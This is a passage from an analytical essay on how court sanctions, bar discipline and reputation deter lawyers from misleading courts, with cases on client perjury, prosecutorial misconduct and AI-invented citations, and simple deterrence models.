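But Gillers raises a problem for his own position. Suppose a lawyer refuses to let her client testify because she is sure he will lie, and the client tells the judge that she is wrong. If the judge accepts the lawyer's view, the lawyer has decided in place of the jury whether the client is credible. If the judge asks the lawyer for her reasons, she will probably have to reveal confidences. Gillers expects such disputes to be very rare and would require strong grounds before a court accepts that a lawyer knows her client will lie.

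Gillers is persuasive about the inconsistencies, but his high threshold for knowledge is easier for lawyers to stay below, which was part of Freedman's complaint. Neither has data on which rule would produce more accurate verdicts, and Gillers doubts that anyone could ever know.

Burger returned to the subject as Chief Justice of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986). Whiteside had stabbed Calvin Love to death during an argument over marijuana in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and claimed self-defence. Whiteside told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had been convinced Love had a gun but had not seen one. About a week before the trial, he mentioned for the first time that he had seen something "metallic" in Love's hand. When his lawyers asked him about this, he replied, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

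Robinson told Whiteside that self-defence required only a reasonable belief that he was in danger, not an actual gun. He warned that if Whiteside testified to seeing something metallic, he would tell the judge he thought the testimony was perjury and try to withdraw. Whiteside testified that he "knew" Love had a gun, but admitted under cross-examination that he had not seen one. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder. He later argued that Robinson's threats had denied him the effective legal help the Constitution guarantees. An appeals court agreed, but all nine Supreme Court justices rejected his claim.

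The justices agreed on less than this suggests. Burger, writing for five of them, endorsed professional standards that require lawyers to reveal a client's perjury. The other four supported only the result, in separate opinions that FindLaw reprints. Justice Brennan dismissed Burger's account of how lawyers should behave as "pure discourse without force of law". Justice Blackmun thought the lie could have backfired. No gun had turned up and other witnesses would have contradicted Whiteside, so jurors might have stopped believing him altogether and convicted him of first-degree murder. In the earlier inequality, h represents this loss. Justice Stevens warned that an honest witness may remember new details on reflection, so a changed story does not prove that a client plans to lie.

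*Nix* allows but does not require states to forbid lawyers from helping with perjury. Most states forbid it and require disclosure if nothing else works, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Dealing with Client Perjury*. Critics of disclosing a planned lie object that the client may still change his mind, as Whiteside did, an objection set out in New York Legal Ethics' *Prospective Client Perjury*.

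Under the rule that the D.C. Bar publishes for lawyers in Washington, a client who plans to lie may tell his story "in a narrative fashion" if the lawyer can neither dissuade him nor withdraw without seriously harming him. The lawyer must not ask questions that draw out the lie or rely on it in the closing argument. *False Testimony in Criminal Cases* notes that the ABA's ethics committee rejected this method. Gillers thinks the method makes no sense, because a client should not tell the lie in any form if the lawyer knows it is coming, and otherwise deserves normal questioning. Washington's rule also protects confidentiality more than most, excusing lawyers from correcting even their own false statements if that would reveal information they must keep confidential.

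### Why it can pay not to ask

The ban on false evidence applies only to lawyers who know that the evidence is false. Shapiro Sher's *A quick review of Rule 3.3* explains that the Model Rules define knowledge as "actual knowledge of the facts in question", though a court can infer it from the circumstances. It gives the example of Rutledge, a defence lawyer who suspects that the alibi his client and the client's father want to give is false. He decides that he does not "know" it to be false and calls them both to testify. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion False Testimony by a Non Client Witness* (2025) confirms that neither suspicion nor a personal belief that testimony is false triggers the duty.

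Lawyers may refuse to offer most evidence that they reasonably believe is false. But a criminal defense lawyer who doesn't believe her client must still let him testify if he wants to, unless she knows that he will lie.

Courts have reasons to set a high standard for concluding that a lawyer knows a client will lie. Gillers describes a case in which a lawyer privately predicted perjury, but the trial judge preferred to leave the question to the jury because the lawyer was not in the best position to decide what was true. Wisconsin's highest court went further in 2004. It held that, except in the most extraordinary circumstances, a lawyer has this knowledge only if the client has directly and unambiguously told the lawyer that he intends to lie.

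A lawyer can avoid hearing such an admission by not asking. Jones's lawyer might ask him what Smith's side could prove, or explain which facts would help him before asking for his account, and never ask what colour the light was. If he later testifies that it was green, she has not knowingly offered false evidence. The comments to Rule 3.3 limit this somewhat, since a lawyer "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood". Not asking can also hurt the client. Robinson could build an honest defence around Whiteside's fear because he had asked what Whiteside actually saw.

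The knowledge standard lowers S, the average formal penalty per discovered lie. Even when false evidence is discovered, a lawyer may escape discipline because nobody can prove she knew it was false. The English ban on recklessness makes this harder, at least on paper, because it also covers advocates who do not care whether they are misleading the court.

### Keeping argument apart from testimony

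Lawyers must not offer their own word as evidence. Rule 3.4(e) forbids them to claim personal knowledge of disputed facts at trial, except when testifying as witnesses. It also bars them from giving a personal opinion on whether a witness is credible or an accused person is guilty, and from referring to facts they do not reasonably believe admissible evidence will support. Jones's lawyer can argue that the evidence points to a green light, but cannot say that she personally believes him.

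This prevents lawyers from giving unsworn evidence that nobody can cross-examine. It also helps a lawyer avoid lying when she argues a claim she does not believe, because she talks about what the evidence shows and says nothing about her own beliefs. Jurors may still assume she is sincere.

Rule 3.7 generally bars a lawyer from acting as the advocate at a trial where she is likely to be a necessary witness. If Jones's lawyer had been in the passenger seat, she would usually have to let someone else argue the case. The rule has exceptions, such as testimony on an uncontested point. It exists because jurors might not be able to tell whether a statement from a lawyer in both roles was evidence or comment on the evidence.

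An AI debater is always both witness and advocate. In the holiday example, the debater arguing for Bali testifies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and argues that the traveller can therefore go there. Using genuine extracts from the source material would only partly separate the roles, because the debaters would still choose which extracts to show.

### What a compliant advocate can still do

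Suppose prosecutors charge Jones with reckless driving. He admits to his lawyer that the light was red, and she knows that a passer-by saw what happened. She cannot call him to testify that the light was green, tell the jury so herself or claim that there were no other witnesses. But she can advise him not to testify, and then nobody can question him about the light in court. She also does not have to tell the prosecution about the passer-by.

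The prosecution's only witness is a pedestrian who saw the red light clearly. Jones's lawyer can bring out the true facts that it was raining, that the pedestrian stood 60 metres away and that she had been looking at her phone just before. In her closing argument, the lawyer can repeat these facts and argue that they leave a reasonable doubt. Lawyers disagree about whether she could also suggest that the light was green. She may not need to, because some jurors will probably draw that conclusion themselves, and she has no duty to correct them.

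Jones's lawyer would have less freedom if Smith were suing him. She would need a non-frivolous basis for any defence, and Smith's lawyer could call Jones as a witness and ask him about the light. But she could still emphasize the rain and the distance, and keep quiet about the passer-by unless Smith's side asked the right question. If she had avoided asking Jones about the light, she could also let him testify that it was green. In both cases, the jury depends on the opposing lawyer to find the passer-by or to ask the pedestrian how well she could see.

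## Court sanctions and bar discipline

The duty of candor deters lies only if somebody enforces it. The judge in the case can punish a lawyer immediately, for instance by fining her or removing her from the case. The licensing authority moves more slowly, but only it can revoke her license. In practice, most American lawyers whom courts catch relying on invented cases pay a modest sum or nothing, and prosecutors who break the rules rarely face discipline.

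### What a judge can do

In federal civil cases, the main tool for sanctioning lawyers is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, that her factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be, and that her legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Rule 11 therefore also covers falsehoods a lawyer would have discovered if she had checked, whereas Rule 3.3 mostly punishes lawyers for what they know to be false.

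Judges seldom used Rule 11 until 1983, when its drafters made sanctions mandatory for every violation and dropped the need to show bad faith. Lawyers then filed so many sanctions motions that the rule became a source of litigation, and critics complained that it discouraged new kinds of civil rights claims. The 1993 version gave judges discretion again and required anyone seeking sanctions to serve the motion on the opponent at least 21 days before filing it. An opponent who withdraws the disputed claim in that time avoids sanctions. Any penalty must be no heavier than needed to deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from doing the same thing again.

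Suppose Smith sues Jones, and Jones's lawyer files a paper stating that the city's signal records show a green light, although she has never looked at them. If Smith's side objects, she can drop the claim within 21 days without penalty under Rule 11. This lets lawyers correct mistakes, but it also means they risk little by making unsupported claims, which is why Justice Scalia opposed the 1993 amendments. The withdrawal period does not apply when the judge, rather than Smith's side, raises the matter by ordering the lawyer to explain why she should not be punished.

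Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Section 1927 of Title 28 of the United States Code, which covers some discovery misconduct, lets a federal judge charge a lawyer personally for the extra costs she causes by multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". The amount depends on how much of the opponent's time she wasted, so she may pay very little for a serious lie that took ten minutes to refute.

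Judges can also impose sanctions under their inherent power, which they hold without any statute or rule because courts could not function otherwise. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). Chambers agreed to sell his Louisiana television station to a company called NASCO, then changed his mind. He tried to put the station's property beyond the court's reach through a sham sale to a trust, then used baseless filings and delays. The trial judge ordered him to pay NASCO's legal costs of nearly $1 million. The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four, ruling that judges may use inherent power against bad faith even where a rule covers some of the same conduct. In 2017 it added that an award meant to compensate the other side can include only the costs the misconduct caused.

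A judge can fine or jail a lawyer for contempt if the lawyer defies or obstructs the court. The judge can also disqualify the lawyer, strike out an improper filing or, in extreme cases, decide the case against the client. Federal courts keep their own lists of admitted lawyers and can suspend lawyers or remove them from the list. But a federal judge cannot take away a state licence and can only refer the lawyer to the authority that issued it.

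### From a complaint to the loss of a licence

Anyone can file a complaint against a lawyer with the state's licensing authority. Its staff dismiss complaints that don't allege a rule violation and investigate the rest, closing many of those too, sometimes with a private warning. If the evidence is strong enough, they file formal charges. The lawyer can contest the charges at a hearing, where the staff must usually prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones. A board or panel recommends a penalty, and in most states the highest court makes the final decision.

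Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) follows one lawyer through this process. In a 2025 lawsuit against the city of Cleveland, Arleesha Wilson filed a brief that cited four cases an AI tool had invented. The city pointed this out about two weeks later. The federal judge asked for copies of the cases, and Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a contempt hearing she offered three other cases, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked her. The judge ordered her to pay $7,500.

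The local bar association brought a complaint covering this and four other client matters before Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct. By her hearing in March 2026, she had paid none of the $7,500. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026. The invented cases were only part of the reason. She had also neglected clients, and one couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. In Ohio, an indefinitely suspended lawyer can apply to return after two years, but disbarment is permanent. Many other states let disbarred lawyers apply for readmission, often after five years.

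The American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions* (1986) grade penalties by what the lawyer knew. They recommend disbarment if a lawyer makes a false statement intending to deceive the court and it causes serious harm. A lawyer who knows that a false statement is before the court and does nothing should generally be suspended, and one who was negligent should receive a reprimand.

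Few complaints lead to any of these penalties. In the Association's surveys from the late 2010s, disciplinary agencies received tens of thousands of complaints a year and publicly disciplined around 3,000 lawyers, out of roughly 1.3 million in the country. The surveys do not sort penalties by offence, so they do not show what share were for dishonesty to courts, but it is probably small. Clients file many of the complaints, and neglect and poor communication are among the most common grounds. A client whose lawyer won by deceiving the judge has no reason to complain, and the opponent may never find out.

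### Prosecutors

Prosecutors are a harder test of the disciplinary system because a court has sometimes already found misconduct before discipline is considered. *Preventable Error* (2010), by Ridolfi and Possley of the Northern California Innocence Project, found 707 California cases between 1997 and 2009 in which a court had ruled that a prosecutor committed misconduct. In 548 of them, the court decided that the misconduct had not made the trial unfair. Over the same period, the state bar took 4,741 public disciplinary actions against lawyers. Ten involved prosecutors, and only six of these concerned the handling of a criminal case.

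The National Registry of Exonerations found a similar pattern in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020), which covers 2,400 people cleared after conviction. Prosecutors had committed misconduct in about 30% of the cases, and a prosecutor was disciplined in only 4% of those. Police officers were disciplined in 19% of the cases in which police had committed misconduct. Both studies count many kinds of misconduct, including improper arguments that deceived nobody, so they do not measure how often dishonest prosecutors go unpunished. But the Registry's cases all involved the conviction of an innocent person, and the most common form of misconduct was hiding evidence.

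Withheld evidence often comes to light too late to matter much to the prosecutor. Michael Morton spent almost 25 years in a Texas prison for his wife's murder before DNA evidence cleared him in 2011. The prosecutor, Ken Anderson, had told the trial judge that he had no evidence favourable to Morton, but he had a transcript showing that the couple's three-year-old son had described the killing and said his father was not at home. By the time this came out, Anderson had become a judge. In 2013 he accepted ten days in jail for contempt and gave up his law licence. Prosecutors are immune from damages claims over their conduct as advocates, so Morton could not have sued him for it. The people best placed to complain are usually in prison, where it is hard to be heard, and their lawyers may have to negotiate with the same prosecutor the following week.

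### Citations to cases that do not exist

Invented citations are a good test of deterrence because they are easy to prove. A judge can establish within minutes that a case does not exist, and the signature on the brief identifies the lawyer responsible. Such citations became common after 2022, when lawyers started using AI chatbots, which can hallucinate plausible references to cases that don't exist.

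Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous. Lawyers suing an airline over a personal injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith largely because of how they behaved after the challenge.

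In *Ayinde* (2025), England's High Court considered two cases involving fake citations. In one, a junior barrister had cited five invented cases in a housing claim and denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either made up the citations deliberately or lied about using AI, and that either was enough for contempt proceedings. They chose not to start them, partly because she was inexperienced, but referred her to her regulator. In the other case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, and his solicitor had not checked it. The judges warned that police could investigate the worst cases as perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

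In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), lawyers from a large firm who were defending Alabama's former prisons chief filed motions containing invented citations. A federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not enough, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases like this one. Because the motions concerned discovery, she relied on her inherent power. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to show her order to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. Her order was partly a way to increase R, the harm from lost reputation, without relying on the news to spread by itself.

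Some penalties in 2026 were heavier still:

- Federal courts barred lawyers from appearing before them. Vaquill, a legal data company, lists a Mississippi order that kept two lawyers out for two years and disqualified two others. Mealey's' *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that an Alabama judge barred a lawyer from the district for misusing AI and then destroying evidence of it.
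- The largest sum against an American lawyer was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The total comes from orders of December 2025 and March 2026.
- New Mexico's highest court held a lawyer in contempt over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented testimony as well as law. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the brief quoted four witnesses who did not exist. He had to pay $5,000 and faces possible discipline.
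- In England, a tribunal struck off a solicitor named Kumar who had cited irrelevant and misdated cases, with AI help, in his answer to his own regulator. As the Law Gazette explains, he was already facing charges after a criminal conviction for undermining immigration law, so the AI citations were not the only ground.

Vaquill (2026) counted 587 entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000. Outcomes also depend on the judges. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals case in which the majority reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of errors.

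### Whether the penalties are working

The total in the database has risen steeply, partly because it can only go up:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The number of new cases has started to fall. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would produce about 200 for the full quarter. Some of this fall may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months.

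Many judges read the earlier rise as a failure of deterrence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of software that detects invented citations, notes that courts have increased sanctions after finding that lighter ones did not stop the conduct. But a rise in the number of cases does not by itself show that deterrence failed. If ten times as many lawyers use AI and five times as many cite invented cases, the share of AI users who do so has halved. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a rough figure of one documented American case per 41,000 lawsuits filed since January 2023, but most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI, and many bad citations go unnoticed.

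Better detection could also explain some of the rise. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts this, asking why nobody has gone back and found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database covers court decisions, and once a lawsuit is over, nobody is paid to reread the briefs and no judge is likely to rule on them.

Charlotin credits the recent decline mainly to better AI tools, but the evidence for that is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks, in which researchers checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a worse result than that of the best earlier models. Newer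 models also cited more cases per document. The test does not cover 2026 models, so Charlotin may be right about this year. However, penalties also became heavier over the same months, and the figures cannot separate their effect from that of better tools.

A falling count might also mean that errors are getting harder to spot. An AI tool can cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, which nobody will notice without reading the case. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) thought such misstatements might be more dangerous in the long run than invented cases. They cited 2024 tests in which legal research tools from Westlaw and Lexis gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

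Opposing lawyers can miss even an invented case. In *Lnu*, an asylum appeal, the government's lawyers did not point out two nonexistent cases cited in the opening brief. The Law Reporters' *Judge Disqualifies Legal Teams After AI Use Leads to Fake Case Citations* (2026) describes a Mississippi contract dispute in which lawyers on both sides relied on AI research without checking it.

### Carelessness first, then the lie

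Most lawyers who file an invented citation probably do not know that it is false. They are deciding whether to spend time checking, so the inequality for a deliberate lie does not apply to them. Suppose a check costs a lawyer $300 of her time, the draft has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and there is a 50% chance that somebody would notice it. A $3,000 fine then costs her $75 on average, which is not enough to justify the check. The outside penalty would have to exceed $12,000. Lost clients and a threat to her licence could easily cost her more than that, but they give her a reason to check only if she knows that the tool invents cases and thinks about it before she signs.

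The lies usually come after the brief is filed. In *Lnu*, law graduates without licences drafted the briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. One of the firm's lawyers, William Rounds, found the two invented cases while preparing for oral argument. His colleague Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief, then told the court they were typographical errors and substituted two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the points at issue. When the judges asked Rounds whether AI was responsible, he denied three times that anyone had used it. A few minutes later, under further questioning, he conceded that it was possible.

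The court suspended both men from practising before it for six months and fined them. It said it was severe because they had repeatedly lacked candor, and that it might have punished them less if they had disclosed the AI use at once. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), which Vaquill quotes, another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her she would probably have paid less if she had been more forthcoming. Judges have sometimes imposed no sanction when they found no bad faith. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI mistakes, gives *United States v. Cohen* as an example.

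This lighter penalty for confessing gives a lawyer a good reason to tell the truth after the court notices a false citation. By then, a further lie is almost certain to be exposed and would multiply the penalty. Sethi and Rounds lied anyway, as did the lawyers in *Mata*, and Wilson tried to obscure the question with 1,395 pages. People under pressure evidently do not always make the calculation described by the inequality, or they badly misjudge e. But these cases produced long judgments, while lawyers who confess promptly attract less attention, so caught lawyers lie less often than the reported orders suggest.

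Most of the American entries do not involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on them. Discipline may keep the lawyers' number down, but so may training, better databases and colleagues who might check their work, and nobody has counted how many filings each group writes with AI.

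### Who disciplines the government's lawyers

All of these penalties depend on a disciplinary authority that is free to act. In 2026, that freedom came into open dispute for lawyers in the U.S. Department of Justice. These lawyers hold state licences, and under the McDade Amendment, which Congress passed in 1998, they must follow each state's ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers working there. The department itself said in 1999 that the law "does not change the enforcement authority" of the states, according to a statement from a litigation group at the D.C. Bar.

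On 5 March 2026 the US Justice Department proposed to review complaints about its current and former lawyers before the states do. JURIST's *US Justice Department proposes rule to review ethics complaints against its attorneys* explains that the Attorney General could ask a state authority to pause any investigative step that needs the lawyer's participation until the department finished its review. The Standing's *DOJ proposes rule letting the Attorney General halt state bar discipline* (2026) reports that if a state refused, the department would "take appropriate action to prevent the bar disciplinary authorities from interfering".

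The department argues that political activists use complaints to attack its senior officials and career lawyers, and so interfere with the Attorney General's legal duty to supervise the government's litigation. America First Legal's *Comment Urging DOJ To Strengthen Proposed Rule* (2026) agrees that complaints are meant to discourage vigorous advocacy, and asks for a stronger rule. The argument has some merit. An investigation brings a lawyer expense, lost time and worry even if it clears her, and an outside penalty that is as likely to fall on honest advocates as on dishonest ones does not encourage honesty.

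Opponents object mainly to the department reviewing complaints against its own lawyers first. The NOBC, the national organization of the lawyers who run disciplinary systems, argues that neither Congress nor the Constitution gives the department this authority. The New York City Bar Association calls the proposal unlawful in its *Comment on the Department of Justice's Proposed Rule Regarding State Bar Complaints*. A lawyer accused of misleading a court on the government's behalf would first answer to the employer that may have benefited. This conflict is clearest when the accused lawyer leads the department. In June 2026, Democracy Defenders Fund, Lawyers Defending American Democracy and 101 former judges asked New York's disciplinary committee to investigate Todd Blanche, the Acting Attorney General, in *Ethics Complaint Against Todd Blanche*. The allegations, which include dishonesty, remain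 unproven, and Blanche's own department could review them first under the proposed rule.

De Haan (2026), in *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*, reports that on 13 May the department also sued the disciplinary authorities in Washington, where many of its lawyers hold licences. One of the cases it cited was against Ed Martin, a former official who had demanded that Georgetown University's law school end its diversity programmes. The department is also trying to stop the case against Jeffrey Clark, a former senior official. In 2025 a disciplinary board recommended disbarring Clark over a draft letter to Georgia officials that misstated what the department had found about the 2020 election. A ruling that Washington cannot discipline federal lawyers for official conduct could protect those who lie to judges, although neither man's case is about that.

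Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System* reports that the attorneys general of 20 states objected to the DOJ's lawsuit to halt Clark's case. They warned that it would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local disciplinary authorities and overturn a centuries-old system. Cummings (2026), in *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails*, sees the lawsuit as the start of a wider campaign to disable attorney discipline in Washington.

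CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%* reports a two-year rise, citing the department's inspector general. Either worse conduct or a campaign of unfounded complaints would produce such a rise. The share of complaints that survive investigation would help distinguish the two, but a rule that paused investigations would delay that evidence.

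As of December 2026, no final rule or court ruling appears to have displaced the states' authority to discipline federal lawyers. The McDade Amendment remains in force, and a federal lawyer who deceives a judge still risks losing a state licence.

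## Reputation with judges

A judge who thinks a lawyer has misled her can believe the lawyer less next time, without holding a hearing or persuading a licensing authority. Reputation here means what a judge expects of an advocate because of the advocate's past conduct, and R in the earlier inequality is how much losing it would hurt the advocate. R can exceed any likely fine for a lawyer who appears before the same judges for decades, but it is zero for one who will never be back. Even advocates with much to lose do not always protect their reputations. Since 2025, many federal judges have stopped taking the word of the U.S. Justice Department, whose lawyers had long enjoyed unusual trust.

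### What has to happen before a lie costs trust

Suppose Jones's lawyer tells the judge that nobody else saw the crossing, and the passer-by comes forward a month after the verdict. The judge may never hear about it, because the case is closed and Smith's side may see no point in telling her. If she does hear, the false statement will hurt the lawyer's reputation only if she remembers it or tells her colleagues, and in a large city the lawyer's next case will probably go to another judge. The lawyer must also keep practising under a name that judges recognize. Reputation scores for AI agents also depend on a lasting identity, and a developer can rename or replace a model.

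For reputation to deter a lawyer from lying, her later cases must also require judges to rely on her word. They rely on it heavily when she asks to postpone a trial because a witness is ill, or assures them that a document no longer exists, but very little when the dispute is about the wording of a statute, which they can read for themselves. Jurors are new to each trial and normally know nothing about a lawyer's past, so her reputation protects judges from lies far more than it protects juries.

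### Repeat players and their lawyers

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter called insurers, finance companies, prosecutors and others who regularly go to court "repeat players". He called people who may go only once in a lifetime, such as injured drivers and divorcing spouses, "one-shotters". His ideal repeat player expects many more cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can think about the long run. V is then small compared with R in the inequality, so lying should be less tempting.

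But Galanter was explaining why repeat players win, not why they might be honest. The "bargaining reputation" he describes comes from standing by one's positions, and an insurer could earn it by refusing reasonable settlements. Courts may also trust regulars merely because they know them. Galanter quotes a study of small claims courts in which a clerk tended to be more receptive to the creditor's version of a dispute than the debtor's because he knew the man telling it. Nothing in the study suggests that the clerk had found creditors more truthful. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on Galanter's essay, argues that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation.

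Smith and Jones are one-shotters, but their lawyers probably are not. Gilson and Mnookin argue in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that clients can therefore borrow a lawyer's reputation. They mainly discuss cooperation between opponents, but their reasoning also applies to honesty toward a judge.

In their example, Able and Baker are fighting over $100, and each has information that would hurt their own case. If both disclose everything, the judge gives each of them $50. If both hide the harmful information, each has to spend $15 to force out some of what the other is hiding, and ends up with $35. If only one hides information, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. Each does better by hiding information whatever the other does, so both hide it and end up with less than if both had disclosed everything.

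Able and Baker cannot rely on promises to be open, because neither has a reason to keep one. But each can hire a lawyer who is known for disclosing everything. If Baker hires a more aggressive lawyer, Able can do the same before the case has cost much. The lawyer's reputation works like a deposit that is forfeited by cheating. It is enough to deter cheating as long as it is worth more than a client would pay the lawyer to cheat.

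Gilson and Mnookin distinguish misconduct that people can observe from misconduct they can prove. An opposing lawyer who knows the case well may be sure that the other side is hiding something but unable to convince a court. She can still warn her colleagues, so a lawyer who deliberately avoided learning the truth can damage his reputation even if no disciplinary board could prove what he knew. But people may draw the wrong conclusion, and an honest lawyer who made a mistake can lose as much trust as a liar, with no hearing at which to explain.

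They also point out ways the deposit can fail. One very large client can threaten to leave unless the lawyer cheats. A lawyer close to retirement has little future business to protect. A law firm lasts longer and usually has more clients, so it can resist such pressure better. But a lawyer in the firm gets most of the benefit from risking its good name and bears only part of the loss.

### How much future business it takes

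In the base example, a lie gains 9 through the verdict and somebody discovers it 37% of the time, so it takes an outside penalty of about 24 to deter it. Suppose there is no formal penalty, but a lawyer whose lie comes to light loses 2 in every later case. This could be a fall of two percentage points in her chance of winning cases that are each worth 100. Suppose also that each later case counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, because distant losses matter less and she may stop practising. Then

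R = 2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38

The expected loss of reputation is 0.37 × 38, or about 14, which is more than the 9 she would gain. Honesty pays, even though the loss in any single case is small. The result depends heavily on how much the future counts:

| Weight of each later case relative to the one before | R | Expected loss from lying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
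| No later cases | 0 | 0 | Lie |
| 0.80 | 8 | 3.0 | Lie |
| 0.90 | 18 | 6.7 | Lie |
| 0.95 | 38 | 14.1 | Honesty |
| 0.99 | 198 | 73.3 | Honesty |

The break-even weight is about 0.92. Adding the formal penalty from the perjury example (S = 10) lowers it to about 0.88. At a weight of 0.95, reputation alone keeps a lawyer who knows exactly when she will retire honest only if she has at least 20 cases left. With five cases left, her R is only about 8.6.

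If the other numbers stay the same but the chance of exposure during the trial falls below about 25%, even an R of 38 no longer deters the lie. A lawyer with a long career ahead of her might therefore avoid plain falsehoods but still rely on omissions and misleading truths, which are harder to catch. Lies are also harder to deter in large cases. If one case is worth 1,000 and her later cases are ordinary, deterring the same lie takes an R of about 243.

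### Building trust in order to spend it

The economist Sobel (1985) examined this temptation in *A Theory of Credibility*. In his model, a listener repeatedly relies on a speaker without knowing whether the speaker is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, meaning that making them takes no money or effort, whether they are true or false. The listener acts on each statement and then learns whether it was true.

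A friend always tells the truth, but an enemy may also do so for a long time, because a lie can do more damage once the listener trusts the speaker. When the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies and uses up that trust. The listener then knows the speaker is an enemy and ignores anything the speaker says afterward. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) discuss the politics of credibility in *Reputation Pays*, with examples that include spies and wage bargaining.

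A lawyer's clean record may be weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose a judge thinks a new lawyer is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, and that an opportunist tells the truth in 80% of the cases she can later check. After ten clean cases, she should be about 90% confident that the lawyer is honest. But if opportunists always tell the truth in small cases and lie only in big ones, ten clean small cases should leave her at 50%. So it makes sense for her to check even a trusted lawyer's claims when a case is unusually important.

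A judge may not need to distrust a lying advocate forever. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a listener who discovers deception only by inspecting, and finds that a temporary punishment can support the same inspection rules as permanently ending the relationship. This matters in court because a judge cannot refuse to hear a licensed lawyer for the rest of his career just because he once misled her.

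Sobel's two types do not quite fit lawyers. Judges already know that every advocate wants to win, but they don't know how far a particular lawyer will go to win.

### Specialists at the Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court should be a good place to observe the effects of reputation, because its nine justices serve for decades and hear the same lawyers repeatedly. One lawyer, Paul Clement, argued 32 cases in the seven terms that began between October 2013 and October 2019, according to *The Elitification of the U.S. Supreme Court and Appellate Lawyering*. The political scientist Kevin McGuire argued in 1995 that justices rely more on experienced lawyers because those lawyers expect to return and would suffer for giving bad information. In cases from the late 1970s and early 1980s, the side that had asked the Court to hear the case won about 65% of the time, and about 74% of the time when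 its lawyer was the more experienced of the two.

Experienced lawyers also seem better at getting the Court to take a case, which it rarely does. *Experience Matters* cites McGuire's evidence that they already had influence at this stage around 1980. In 2008, the law professor Richard Lazarus found that specialists' share of the successful requests from parties other than the federal government had risen from about 6% in 1980 to more than half in 2007.

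These figures do not separate the effect of trust from other explanations. Specialists may write better briefs, have more money behind them and turn down hopeless cases. SCOTUSblog notes that first-timers and repeat players differ in important ways, which makes the two sides in a case very hard to compare. *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* (Lat, 2025) reports a study in which the most famous advocates, whose clients pay more than $2,000 an hour, had only a slight edge over others. If reputation mattered a great deal, they should win far more often.

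A reputation may still be valuable even if the edge is slight. A trial judge deciding whether to believe that a file is missing may depend more on trust than the justices do, because the justices mostly decide questions of law, and they and their clerks can check a lawyer's citations. A loss of two points per case also adds up over a career, as the calculation above shows.

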